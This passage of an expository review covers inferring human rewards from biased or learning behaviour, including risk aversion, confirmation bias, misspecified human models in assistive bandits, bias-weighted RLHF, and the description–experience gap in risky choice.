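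*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for people who compare pairs of options. It models the log-odds of a choice as a default, such as a habit, plus the difference in reward multiplied by the attention the person pays. Suppose an owner asks for the safe lunch 73 per cent of the time, which gives log-odds of 1. If the owner's attention is 1, the safe lunch may be better by one point with no default, or worse by one point with a habit worth 2 in its favour. For any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults fits the comparisons exactly. The paper concludes that neither more comparisons nor a larger reward model can recover the rewards by themselves. A prior over rewards doesn't help either, because the data cannot correct it between explanations that fit equally well.

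### Assumptions and outside data

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge each other's goals and mistakes and often agree, so they must share assumptions that did not come from observing behaviour alone. A robot would need some of these assumptions too.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much can be learned under modest assumptions. Twelve kinds of simulated people moved through grid mazes towards squares with different rewards. Some planned optimally, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the chance of slipping off course. A program used 8,000 demonstrations to train a neural network to imitate how the person planned, while also inferring the rewards. The method assumed that the person planned the same way in every maze.

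Each version of the program also made one further assumption, or none. One version knew the rewards in 7,000 of the demonstrations. Another assumed that the person was close to optimal, so its network started out as a copy of an optimal planner. The score is the share of the maximum reward that an optimal plan would earn if it used the inferred rewards:

| What the program assumes | Average score |
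|---|---|
| The person is optimal | 67.0% |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Planner learned, some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Planner learned, person close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Planner learned, neither assumption | 2.6% |

Either assumption was enough to avoid the failure in the last row. When the person was optimal, the version in that row predicted 72 per cent of the moves in new mazes, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from an optimal planner. Yet it scored 2.6 per cent on rewards, while the other version scored 88.5 per cent. The prediction figures are rough because several moves are often equally good, but accurate predictions clearly did not imply accurate rewards.

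Learning the planner lowered scores because the neural network planned imprecisely. When the person acted optimally, a program with an exact planner scored 98 per cent, while those with learned planners scored about 87 per cent. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend combining data with what is already known about human biases.

None of their simulated people had a curved value function, and for risk aversion the two assumptions are not equally useful. A robot that assumes the person is close to optimal will tend to read a preference for the safe arm as evidence that the safe arm is better. That pushes its estimate of α towards 1, which is the wrong direction in the example. Known payoffs do solve the problem. If the robot knows that two outcomes are worth 4 and 10, and infers that the person perceives them as 2 and 3.16, then

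$$\alpha=\frac{\ln(3.16/2)}{\ln(10/4)}=0.5 .$$

Once the robot knows the payoffs of some outcomes, it can convert the perceived value of every other gain into a payoff. Koller and colleagues mention a supervised training phase as future work, which could provide these known outcomes. Sums of money would be the simplest choice, but the robot would then have to assume that the perceived value of money curves in the same way as the perceived value of meals. Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

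Even when the payoffs are known, a person's choices may be consistent with a wide range of risk attitudes. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2024) distinguish three problems: learning the person's attitude to risk when the rewards are known, learning the rewards when the attitude is known, and learning both. Koller and colleagues' robot faces the second. Lazzati and Metelli study the first and leave the third, which they call the most challenging, for future work.

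Their model assumes that people choose without random error and don't distort probabilities. If such a person prefers a sure 4 to a 50% chance of 10, the robot learns only that α is below about 0.76. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two risk attitudes can explain the same behaviour in one environment but lead to entirely different behaviour when the odds or rewards change. Observing the person in more environments narrows the range of possible attitudes. Observing optimal behaviour under all possible odds and rewards would identify the attitude exactly, but nobody could collect that much data.

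A robot also has to know whether the person is judging the winnings from each step or the total so far. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 people from their laboratory what they would do at each step of a five-step game with money as the reward. Ten of them changed their choices depending on how much they had already won. A robot that treated each step as a separate gamble would misread those ten people's choices.

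### Biases that distort the evidence

Biechy and colleagues' learners, as described earlier, use Thompson sampling and misperceive the successes and failures themselves.

In their first model, the bias is static. The person registers a true success as a success with probability q₁ and mistakes a failure for a success with probability q₀, whatever they currently believe. An arm with a true success rate of μ_k then seems to have the rate

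$$\nu_k=q_1\,\mu_k+q_0\,(1-\mu_k).$$

Induction shows that choices cannot distinguish this person from an unbiased one whose arms really have the rates ν_k. Both start with the same beliefs. If they have registered the same outcomes so far, they still have the same beliefs and choose each arm with the same probability. Whichever arm k they choose, the next outcome registers as a success with probability ν_k for both, so the same argument applies to the next round.

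In simulations of up to 800 rounds, neither standard classifiers nor the best possible decision rule could tell the two apart; their accuracy was 0.500 ± 0.003. A small language model given the lists of choices did no better.

How much this matters to a robot depends on the bias. If q₁ is larger than q₀, the arms keep their order, so a robot that copies the person's eventual favourite will do well without knowing about the bias. This applies to the person described earlier, who missed half of all successes. Biases that reverse the order are the dangerous ones. With q₁ = 0.3 and q₀ = 0.8, arms that succeed 80 and 40 per cent of the time seem to succeed 40 and 60 per cent of the time. The person then settles on the worse arm, just as someone would for whom that arm was better, and their choices look exactly the same.

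A robot that chooses the arms learns no more than a passive observer. The induction still holds if the robot picks each pull based on the person's proposals, because the two people still register outcomes with the same probabilities. The result therefore also applies to the assistive bandit of Chan and colleagues, in which the robot controls the pulls but sees no outcomes.

#### The confirmation trap

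The second model describes confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. The person always registers successes, but is less likely to register a failure the more they expect a success. If the person expects an arm to succeed with probability m, a failure registers with probability at most

$$C\,(1-m)^{p},\qquad C>0,\; p>1 .$$

With C = 1 and p = 2, a person who expects success 90 per cent of the time registers at most one failure in a hundred. This can trap the person on a mediocre arm. If they have pulled it several times and registered only successes, each further success raises their confidence, which makes them less likely to register the next failure and less likely to try another arm. Biechy and colleagues prove that both probabilities can shrink so fast that their sums over all future rounds are finite. The person then has a positive chance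 of never registering a failure and never leaving the arm, so expected regret grows linearly. The proof assumes that the person starts out somewhat pessimistic about the other arms.

In one simulation, four arms succeeded 50, 80, 60 and 30 per cent of the time, and the person started with a high opinion of the first arm and a low opinion of the others. The person got stuck on the first arm in 1,824 of 4,000 games. By round 1,000 the average regret was 17 times that of an unbiased person with the same starting beliefs, and it was still growing by about 0.3 points per round. These starting beliefs made getting stuck likely, so the factor of 17 illustrates how bad the loss can get rather than a typical loss.

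A person with confirmation bias has plenty of evidence about the favoured arm but misreads it, whereas the greedy learner in the "1½-arm bandit" only lacks evidence. It is still an open question whether an observer who sees only choices could detect this kind of bias.

### Testing for bias with forced failures

Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can detect confirmation bias by interfering with the rewards. The observer makes the person pull one arm several times, replaces every reward with a failure, and then lets the person choose freely. An unbiased person learns that the arm is bad and leaves it, while a strongly biased person registers most of the failures as successes and chooses it again. This test is guaranteed to work only if the person is confident in the arm beforehand.

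In simulations, 16 forced failures were enough to classify people correctly 95 per cent of the time, though the theory guarantees this accuracy only after 260. In a gentler version, the person always chooses freely, and the observer spoils the reward only when the person picks the arm under test. This took 27 rounds, but an unbiased person had about 10 forced failures instead of 16, because they soon abandoned the arm.

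The simulated bias was extreme, though. At the start of the test, the biased person expected success five times in six and registered only about one failure in 3,600. When the person registered one failure in nine, the first version of the test needed 24 rounds, and the gentler version did not reach the same accuracy within 600 rounds. Biechy and colleagues also had a language model play the person. The more confident it became, the more likely it was to report a failure as a success, but it did so at most 35 per cent of the time.

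The test can also fail when the bias is static. A person who misses some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success will register each forced failure correctly, as an unbiased person does. If the person sometimes mistakes failures for successes, forced failures would reveal some difference, but nobody has worked out how many the observer would need.

The test would also miss risk aversion. Koller and colleagues' simulated human keeps an accurate record, so a run of failures would lower its estimate of the arm's value, and the test would classify the human as unbiased. Their robot could not run the test anyway, because it chooses which arm to pull but does not control the reward.

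A household robot would have to spoil 16 lunches in a row. Biechy and colleagues consider even this number far too disruptive for real use and write that "fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited". They would allow such tests only with consent, when little is at stake, and when the person can check the evidence. They also point out that detecting a bias doesn't correct it, and that a person who sticks with an arm may be right about it.

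Pooling data from many people who face the same arms might be less intrusive. If a hundred households order from the same two kitchens, their combined choices might reveal how good the kitchens are, and the robot would need to test only the few households it still couldn't classify. But if the robot allows for any possible set of environments, a population of biased people in one environment can look like an unbiased population in another.

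### Learners whose mistakes fade

If the person's errors disappear with experience, an observer can learn more from their choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies two kinds of learner, neither of which has a lasting bias. The first is a no-regret learner, whose average regret per round falls to zero. An observer can find the best arm by copying this learner's last choice, as described earlier, but cannot in general learn the full reward function.

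The proof uses a learner who always picks the same arm. This behaviour is optimal if only that arm gives a reward, and also if all the arms give the same reward. An observer who estimates the rewards from these choices must be far off in at least one of the two cases, however long they watch. The error is harmless if the robot only has to pull the best arm, but it becomes a problem if that arm becomes unavailable and the robot has to choose among the others.

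The second kind of learner follows the Boltzmann rule, and its estimates approach the true rewards over time. This learner never stops choosing worse arms occasionally, and how often it does so shows how much worse they are. If p(a) is the share of rounds in which the learner chose arm a, and N is the number of arms, the observer can estimate each reward as

$$\hat R(a)=\frac{1}{\theta}\left(\ln p(a)-\frac1N\sum_{b}\ln p(b)\right)+\bar R .$$

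Choices reveal only differences between rewards, so the observer must also know or assume the average reward, R̄. Suppose an owner with θ = 1 asks for one lunch 73 per cent of the time and another 27 per cent. If the average reward is 5.5 points, the observer estimates the two rewards at 6 and 5 points. The paper proves that the error in these estimates shrinks over time, although slowly for arms the learner rarely picks.

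So the learner that keeps wasting some rounds forever reveals its full preferences. But this guarantee depends on the learner's estimates approaching the true rewards. A risk-averse learner's estimates approach the perceived values instead, so the same formula would accurately estimate those values rather than the true rewards.

### What reward classes add

All the results in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, and the proof that a static bias is undetectable, assume that the observer sees choices but not outcomes. Koller and colleagues' robot also sees reward classes, which help with some of these problems.

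Observed outcomes make it possible to recover the probability weights, because the robot needs the outcome frequencies for that calculation. They can also expose a static bias if the robot knows which label means success. In Biechy and colleagues' simulation, an observer who saw the true rewards learned to tell biased people from unbiased ones.

They do not separate curvature from payoff, because the derivation at the start of this section already assumed that the robot knew every arm's odds. They also do not affect Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which already assumes that the observer knows everything about the environment except the rewards. If a learner only ever pulls one arm, a passive observer would see labels only from that arm.

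Labels can also leave the robot unsure whether a person has a bias or just a different taste. Suppose each meal is either spicy or mild, and the owner prefers the kitchen that serves more mild meals. The owner may enjoy spicy food but misjudge most meals because of the order-reversing bias described above, or may enjoy mild food and judge most meals correctly. In both cases the owner registers 80 per cent of mild meals and 30 per cent of spicy ones as good, and makes the same requests. The robot knows exactly how often each kitchen serves each kind of meal, but it cannot tell which kind the owner would be better off eating.

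## What a wrong human model costs

A robot's designer often cannot infer a person's bias from choices alone, so the designer has to assume a model of the human, which will never be exactly right. Chan and colleagues measured how a wrong model affects the human's reward when the human is still learning. They paired each trained robot with every simulated human, including those it had not encountered in training. Each row below is a robot, named after the human it was trained to help, and each column is the human it was paired with. The figures show how much reward the human gained or lost over 50 rounds, compared with playing alone.

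| Robot trained for | ε-greedy human | Win-stay-lose-shift human | Thompson human | UCL human | Gittins human | ε-optimal human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 2.13 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 1.76 | −1.09 | 0.24 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | −0.60 | 3.75 | 0.66 | −1.19 | −0.28 | 1.17 |
| Thompson sampling | −2.18 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2.51 | −0.77 | 1.24 |
| UCL | −2.20 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 2.43 | −0.85 | 1.28 |
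| Gittins index | −0.11 | −2.21 | −1.53 | 0.74 | −0.71 | −3.09 |
| ε-optimal | −3.95 | −1.97 | −0.19 | 1.28 | −1.50 | 1.46 |

The ε-optimal robot models every human as a noisy expert, and it helped only one of the five learners, UCL. The ε-greedy learner lost the most, 3.95 points. With a robot that modeled it correctly, the same learner gained 2.13 points, so the wrong assumption lowered its result by about 6 points in a game where choosing at random loses 15.

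Mistaking an expert for a learner usually did less harm than mistaking a learner for an expert. A noisy expert gained 1.46 points from a robot with the correct human model and still gained 0.24 from one designed for an ε-greedy learner. Only the robot designed for a Gittins learner seriously harmed an expert. A designer who can't tell whether someone is still learning would therefore usually do better to assume they are.

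The ε-greedy robot was the only one that helped all four learners with room for improvement. It gained an average of 1.29 points across those four, while robots with the correct model gained 2.23 and the ε-optimal robot lost 1.21. An ε-greedy human mostly proposes the arm with the best record, and the other learners also tend to favour arms that have done well. A robot that has learned to work with that tendency probably suits them all reasonably well. The ε-greedy human, however, gained only from the ε-greedy robot.

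Small differences in the table mean little. For example, the UCL human did slightly better with the robot trained with Thompson sampling than with the robot trained with UCL. A perfectly trained robot would do at least as well as any other robot with the human it was trained with, so reversals like this suggest that the training was imperfect.

Testing a risk-averse human in this experiment would have revealed little, because every arm paid either 1 or 0. Under CPT, an arm that pays 1 with probability p has a perceived value of w⁺(p), which rises with p, so the person would still rank the arms correctly. CPT can reverse the ranking of two arms only when the payoff sizes also differ, as in the lunch example.

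### Biases as changes to a planning equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared a wider range of biases, in tasks where each action also changes the person's situation. The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. A rational person values each state by the Bellman equation:

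$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+d\,V(s')\bigr].$$

Here r is the immediate reward and d, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. The equation defines the value of a state through the values of the states that may follow it. Chan, Critch and Dragan produced eight biases by changing one part of the equation at a time, each with a parameter for its strength:

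| Part changed | What the biased person does |
|---|---|
| Maximum | Chooses by the Boltzmann formula instead of always taking the best action |
| Probabilities | Misjudges how predictable the results of an action are, or exaggerates the chance of good or bad results |
| Reward | Feels gains and losses on a curved scale and gives losses a different weight ("prospect bias") |
| Sum of present and future reward | Cares about the best single moment more than the total |
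| Discounting | Neglects the future, in one of three ways |

The study used simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's true rewards to check an inference. The main test used 20 small random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states had rewards, each with four possible values, for a total of 64 possible reward functions. With so few, a computer could apply Bayes' rule exactly, so a poor result could not come from a poor search algorithm.

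The score was the log loss (lower is better), −ln P(R\* | choices), where R\* is the true reward function. An observer who is certain of R\* scores 0, one who thinks all 64 functions equally likely scores ln 64, or about 4.16, and one who is nearly certain of a wrong function can score far higher.

### Biases that reveal more than rational choice

With 30 observed moves and the correct model, the observer learned more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one for seven of the eight biases, at one or more strengths of each. The most informative person greatly overrated the chance of good results. The second thought an action's possible results were almost equally likely, and the third was a Boltzmann person with a rationality coefficient of 10. This ranking uses the best setting for each bias, and many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference harder.

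A rational person's choices reveal only which option is best. A rational owner who knows both kitchens always orders from the better one, whether it leads by 1 point or 4. A Boltzmann owner with θ = 1 orders from the better kitchen 73 per cent of the time when it leads by 1 point and 98 per cent of the time when it leads by 4.

Chan, Critch and Dragan prove that this contrast can be arbitrarily large. In their example, one action is worth 0 and the other is worth a positive whole number up to some limit. The rational person's behaviour carries no information about that number, while the Boltzmann person's choice probabilities determine it. However, the proof assumes that the observer knows those probabilities exactly. The Boltzmann person chooses the better action 98.2 per cent of the time when it leads by 4 points and 99.3 per cent when it leads by 5, and an observer would need roughly a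 thousand orders to tell these rates apart reliably.

Short-sightedness can help for a similar reason. In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into a lane while keeping up its speed, and the observer considered four weights the driver might give to speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever the weight, so the observer's log loss was 1.383, almost the same as the 1.386 of an observer who had seen nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the log loss fell to 0.69.

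Prospect bias was the only one of the eight types that never improved inference at any strength. It is also the closest to the risk-averse human of Koller and colleagues, though it is simpler than CPT. Prospect bias replaces each gain r with ln(1 + r), transforms losses the same way but multiplies them by a constant, and leaves probabilities unchanged.

This is probably because the person plans perfectly for the distorted rewards, and so again reveals only which option seems best. The logarithm also makes rewards harder to tell apart, since rewards of 1 and 4 feel like 0.69 and 1.61.

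In the two-armed example, with even odds and no random error, an unbiased person's choice shows whether the payoff ratio L/s is above or below 2, and the risk-averse human's choice shows whether it is above or below 8. An assistive robot that expected very high ratios might learn more about L from the risk-averse human's choice. But the robot needs to know which arm is better, and the unbiased person's choice shows this because the risky arm is better exactly when the ratio is above 2.

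Chan, Critch and Dragan concede that if the robot only had to act well in the same situation as the person, a rational person would be the ideal teacher, because the robot could imitate them. Inferring rewards becomes useful when the robot faces a new situation or can do things the person can't.

### When no inference would be better

The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When the observer instead assumed a Boltzmann person with a coefficient of 10, the log loss rose sharply and could exceed that of an observer who made no inference. This increase was much larger than the differences in log loss between correctly modelled biases.

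One example is a person in a grid who plans at most four steps ahead. The person walks to a small reward nearby because the larger one is more than four steps away. An observer who assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the near reward can't be much smaller than the far one.

The lunch example shows how quickly such an error grows. Suppose the robot initially thinks the risky kitchen is equally likely to be one point better or one point worse than the safe one. The risky kitchen is better, but the owner reacts too strongly to inedible meals and asks for the safe lunch 73 per cent of the time. A robot that assumes undistorted choices with θ = 1 multiplies the odds that the safe kitchen is better by 2.7 after each request for a safe lunch, and divides them by 2.7 after each request for a risky one. After 30 requests, about 22 of them for the safe lunch, the odds wrongly favour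 the safe kitchen by about a million to one.

The robot's log loss is then about 14, compared with 0.69 before it saw any requests. The loss would be about 140 if the robot assumed θ = 10, and 1.6 if it assumed θ = 0.1, which is still worse than at the start. It would stay at 0.69 only if the robot assumed θ = 0 and therefore ignored the requests.

The loss in meals is less dramatic. A robot that tossed a coin every day would lose half a point per lunch, while the owner alone loses 0.73 and the overconfident robot loses a full point. A robot can therefore do worse by learning from someone than by never having watched them. This doesn't justify ignoring requests in general, because tossing a coin would be a poor choice for an owner whose safe kitchen really was better.

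### The right bias with the wrong parameters

Chan, Critch and Dragan also tested models that were only partly wrong. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias at the wrong strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann choices. An observer who assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness also beat the Boltzmann observer. This was true when the observer thought the person discounted the future too steeply but the person actually planned a fixed number of steps ahead, and when the two were reversed.

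This is encouraging for a robot that can't measure every owner's CPT parameters, but a better inference may still lead to the wrong choice. In the two-armed example with payoffs of 4 and 10, the human with α = γ = 0.5 switches to the risky arm once it has paid off on about 93 per cent of its pulls. The true ratio L/s is 2.5, and the robot has to infer a ratio above 2 to choose correctly at even odds. A robot that sees the switching point w⁺(p)L^α = s^α and solves it for L/s reaches these answers:

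| What the robot assumes | Inferred L/s | Arm it chooses at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 1.08 | safe |
| 1992 medians (α = 0.88, γ = 0.61) | 1.39 | safe |
| Correct α, median γ | 1.8 | safe |
| Correct α and γ | 2.5 | risky |

The median parameters move the estimate about a fifth of the way from the undistorted answer to the true one. This would improve the log loss, but the robot still chooses the safe arm and loses a point per round. Even with the correct α, an error of 0.11 in γ is enough to change its choice.

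How much error the robot can tolerate depends on how close the two arms are. If the large payoff were 20 instead of 10, the true ratio would be 5, and the human would switch when the risky arm's record reached about 72 per cent. A robot with the correct α and the median γ would then infer a ratio of about 3.3 and choose correctly. With both median parameters, it would infer 1.98, which is slightly too low to choose correctly.

 

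### How small an error is small enough

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2023) proves that an arbitrarily small error in a human model's predictions of behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred rewards. It also proves that the reward error is at most proportional to the model error if the model is strongly log-concave in the rewards. Roughly, this means that the log-probability of the observed choices falls at least as fast as some fixed parabola as the assumed rewards move away from the best fit.

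A Boltzmann choice between two kitchens shows what the condition rules out. If the owner orders from the better kitchen with probability p, the inferred gap between them is

$$\Delta=\frac1\theta\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With θ = 1 and p near 73 per cent, an error of one percentage point in p changes the estimated gap by about 0.05 points of satisfaction. But raising p from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, less than a tenth of a percentage point, raises the estimated gap from 6.9 to 9.2. The log-probability barely changes with the gap in that range, so tiny errors in the model change the estimate a lot.

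Koller and colleagues' robot can also fail the condition because different payoffs can explain the human's requests equally well. Given a single record, payoffs of 4 and 10 fit the requests as well as payoffs of about 2.5 and 4 do. The log-probability is flat along a curve of such pairs, so a small error can shift the estimate along it.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in the human model are harmless when data are unlimited. If a robot assumes Boltzmann choices and only needs to find the optimal behaviour, the main condition is that the person's most probable actions are the optimal ones, whatever their exact probabilities. An ε-optimal person meets this condition, even though the Boltzmann formula describes that person badly. A risk-averse owner meets it if they order from the worse kitchen 49 per cent of the time, but not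 if they do so 51 per cent of the time.

### Estimating a partner's attitude to risk

A robot can try to infer a person's attitude to risk while working with them, instead of fixing its human model in advance. Smith and Zhang (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, propose an agent that does this with a partner in a shared task. In simulations, the agent significantly improved the team's performance and coordination compared with one that assumed a rational partner. It also followed the partner's risk preferences more closely and made the interaction more predictable.

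Such an agent needs to know how partners with different attitudes would behave. Smith and Zhang describe one way to generate these policies in a short paper for a volume that Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025) edited, *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*. It adapts Q-learning, a standard method in which a program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how good each action is and repeatedly adjusts it. Their version lists every state that might follow the action, with its probability p_i, and treats the list as a gamble:

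$$\tau=\bigl\{\bigl(r(s,a)+d\,V(s'_i),\;p_i\bigr)\bigr\},\qquad Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\,\bigl[\mathrm{CPT}(\tau)-Q(s,a)\bigr].$$

The step size η sets how far each adjustment goes. An ordinary program would move Q towards the gamble's average, while this one moves it towards the gamble's CPT value. With two players, the states and actions cover both. Each player reasons a limited number of steps about the other and chooses with some random error. Smith and Zhang train over a range of CPT parameters, so they need no human data beforehand.

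Given such a set of policies, a few choices can be informative. For example, a partner might choose ten times between $100 for sure and an 80 per cent chance of $130. With θ = 0.1, someone who goes by expected dollars takes the sure money 40 per cent of the time, and someone with the 1992 median parameters takes it 79 per cent of the time. If the partner takes it eight times, the odds in favour of the second description over the first rise by a factor of about 28.

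This calculation relies on the robot knowing the payoffs. In an assistive bandit, the robot doesn't know them and may be unable to distinguish a more curved value function from different payoffs. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (2020) had already posed the harder problem of recovering people's rewards, risk attitudes and depth of reasoning together. Its example involves two people who must leave a room through particular doors without colliding.

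A wrong estimate can also hurt performance. In a workshop paper, Smith and Zhang paired robots trained for risk-averse partners with risk-seeking partners, and robots trained for risk-seeking partners with risk-averse ones. Both in simulation and with people, these teams earned less and completed fewer tasks than correctly matched teams. They also took more risks when the human was risk-averse and fewer when the human was risk-seeking, the opposite of what each human would have wanted. Smith and Zhang conclude that a robot should plan for the possibility that its estimate is wrong.

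### Weighting answers by how biased they look

Horter and colleagues keep the Boltzmann model but give every comparison its own rationality coefficient. A language model first estimates the probability D_i that the rater's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The coefficient for that comparison is then

$$\theta_i=\frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-k\,(c-D_i)\bigr)},$$

where c is the level of suspicion at which the coefficient drops to one half, and k sets how abruptly it drops. An answer that looks unbiased gets a coefficient near 1, and one that looks biased gets a coefficient near 0.

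They tested this on two sets of questions designed to provoke cognitive biases. For each question they paired a correct answer with a biased one, and simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and then used it to train a language model. On the larger set, with 29 types of bias, the results were:

| Language model | Correct answers |
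|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% |
| Trained with a fixed coefficient of 1 | 1.8% |
| Trained with a coefficient for each comparison | 67.6% |

Fixed coefficients of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 failed about as badly as 1, and so did random ones. A short calculation explains why. For one question on its own, let Δ be the reward model's estimate of how much better the correct answer is. Let g be the coefficient for the one comparison that favours the correct answer, and b the coefficient for each of the three that favour the biased one. Training maximises

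$$\ln\sigma(g\Delta)+3\ln\sigma(-b\Delta),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

At Δ = 0 the slope of this expression is (g − 3b)/2, so the correct answer gains an advantage only if g is more than three times b. Any fixed coefficient makes g and b equal. If biased answers outnumber correct ones five to one, g has to be more than five times b. In that harder test the method still reached 53.5 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for the fixed coefficient.

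The method can therefore reverse a ranking, which a uniform reduction in trust cannot do. But it relies on a language model judge to identify which answer is biased. Compared with the fixed coefficient, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points on the 21 types of bias where the judge was right more than 85 per cent of the time, but by at most one point on the four types where the judge was close to chance. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples per type to detect where the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its scores there.

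A household robot would have trouble finding such a judge. A judge can find the mistaken answer to a test question by reasoning about the question, but a request for the safe lunch contains no such mistake. Whether the request reflects a bias depends on what the meals are worth to the owner, which is what the robot is trying to learn. To rank the risky kitchen first for the owner who asks for the safe lunch 73 per cent of the time, the robot would have to count each of those requests as less than 0.37 of a request for the risky kitchen. The same discount would mislead it about an unbiased owner who asks for the safe lunch just as often because it is better by a point.

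### Changing how people answer

The remaining option is to keep the model and bring people's answers closer to it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, aiming to change how people turn what they want into answers without changing what they want. They ran three studies in which participants compared short stretches of behaviour. In the first they showed participants the quantities that the assumed model uses, in the second they trained participants to follow the model, and in the third they changed the wording of the question. All three interventions had significant effects.

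The designer can show people the quantities only if the rewards are already known, so that intervention is more a test of whether people can follow a model than a way to learn from them. Training and rewording don't have this limitation. Chan, Critch and Dragan suggest training people in the opposite direction, to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, because their behaviour would then reveal more about their rewards.

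For the lunch owner, the simplest remedy might be for the robot to ask which kitchen should supply the next 300 lunches, instead of asking about one lunch at a time. As calculated earlier, even Koller and colleagues' simulated human would prefer the risky kitchen if it judged the total. The robot would then need no model of the distortion, provided the owner thought about the total and didn't just imagine one bad lunch.

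## What experiments with people show

Tversky and Kahneman estimated CPT's parameters from people who could read the odds of every gamble before choosing. Koller and colleagues apply the theory to a simulated human who has to learn the odds by trying the arms. People who learn odds this way often make the opposite choice from people who read them. They may also avoid a risky arm for reasons unrelated to distorted values.

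### Odds people read and odds people learn

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa choices between two options. Half the students read the payoffs and their probabilities on a screen. The other half saw only two buttons, and each click drew one payoff from that button's option. They could click as often as they liked at no cost before choosing which button to play for money. Each student answered three of the six problems below, so each percentage comes from 25 people. The CPT predictions use the 1992 median parameters and the true probabilities.

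| First option | Second option | CPT predicts | Chose first option after reading the odds | Chose first option after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for sure | second | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | first | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | lose 3 for sure | second | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | lose 3 for sure | first | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for sure | first | 48% | 20% |
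| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | first | 64% | 12% |

CPT predicts what most readers chose in five of the six problems, and the readers were almost evenly split in the sixth. It wrongly predicts what most samplers chose in all six. CPT gives rare outcomes more weight than their probability warrants, but the samplers chose as if they gave rare outcomes too little weight.

Every draw counts in a bandit, unlike in this experiment. Hertwig and colleagues cite an earlier study by Barron and Erev in which people chose repeatedly between an 80 per cent chance of 4 and a sure 3, and learned only from the payoffs they received. These people took the gamble 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent in a study by Kahneman and Tversky that described the options. Koller and colleagues' simulated human would take it about 32 per cent of the time once its estimates matched the true odds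 and its exploration bonuses had evened out, so in this problem it behaves more like people who read a description of the gamble than people who learn from payoffs.

The difference between the two kinds of choice is called the description–experience gap. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people, all from experiments with free sampling. The share of people choosing a given option differed between them by 9.7 percentage points on average, in the direction expected if people underweight rare events. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe and the other risky, but on the same measure it almost disappeared when both were risky. The lunch example and Koller and colleagues' simulation both set a safer arm against a riskier one, so they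 resemble the case in which choices between described gambles are the poorest guide to choices from experience. A preliminary analysis by Wulff and colleagues found a gap of similar size in experiments where every draw counts.

### What small samples explain

Much of the gap arises because people stop sampling early. The students in Hertwig and colleagues' experiment drew a median of 15 times, or about seven times per button. In the problem with a 10 per cent chance of 32 points, 18 of the 25 students who sampled never saw the prize. In the larger data set, the median was 20 draws, and in 36 per cent of cases people never saw at least one possible outcome.

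Small samples can produce the pattern without any distortion. Suppose someone draws five times from each button, remembers every payoff and picks the button with the higher average. They will take the 80 per cent chance of 4 over the sure 3 about 74 per cent of the time, because five draws usually include at most one failure. They will take the 10 per cent chance of 32 only 41 per cent of the time, because in most samples the prize never appears. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, credit Fox and Hadar with the objection that such sampling error accounts for the gap.

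Koller and colleagues' robot is well placed to deal with sampling error because it sees the same outcomes as its owner. If the owner has never had an excellent meal from the second kitchen, the robot has no record of one either, so it has no reason to attribute the owner's reluctance to a distorted view of risk.

A robot that took the odds from somewhere else, such as other households' orders, would have no such protection. Suppose it knows that the risky arm pays a large prize 10 per cent of the time and the safe arm always pays 3 points. Its owner, like the samplers in the table, asks for the risky arm 20 per cent of the time. With θ = 1, a CPT robot using the 1992 median parameters would estimate the prize at about 9 points instead of 32, and a robot that assumed only noise would estimate it at 16. Both would wrongly choose the safe arm, but the CPT robot's estimate would be further off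 because it corrects for a tendency to overweight small probabilities that this owner doesn't have.

Small samples do not fully explain the gap. With the median parameters, CPT predicts that people will prefer the 4-point gamble to a sure 3 only if it has paid off on at least 94 per cent of their draws. Someone who draws seven times would therefore have to see no failures. Only about a fifth of such people would, yet 88 per cent of the samplers took the gamble. Wulff and colleagues also looked separately at cases in which the frequencies people saw were within 10 per cent of the true probabilities, and the gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data.

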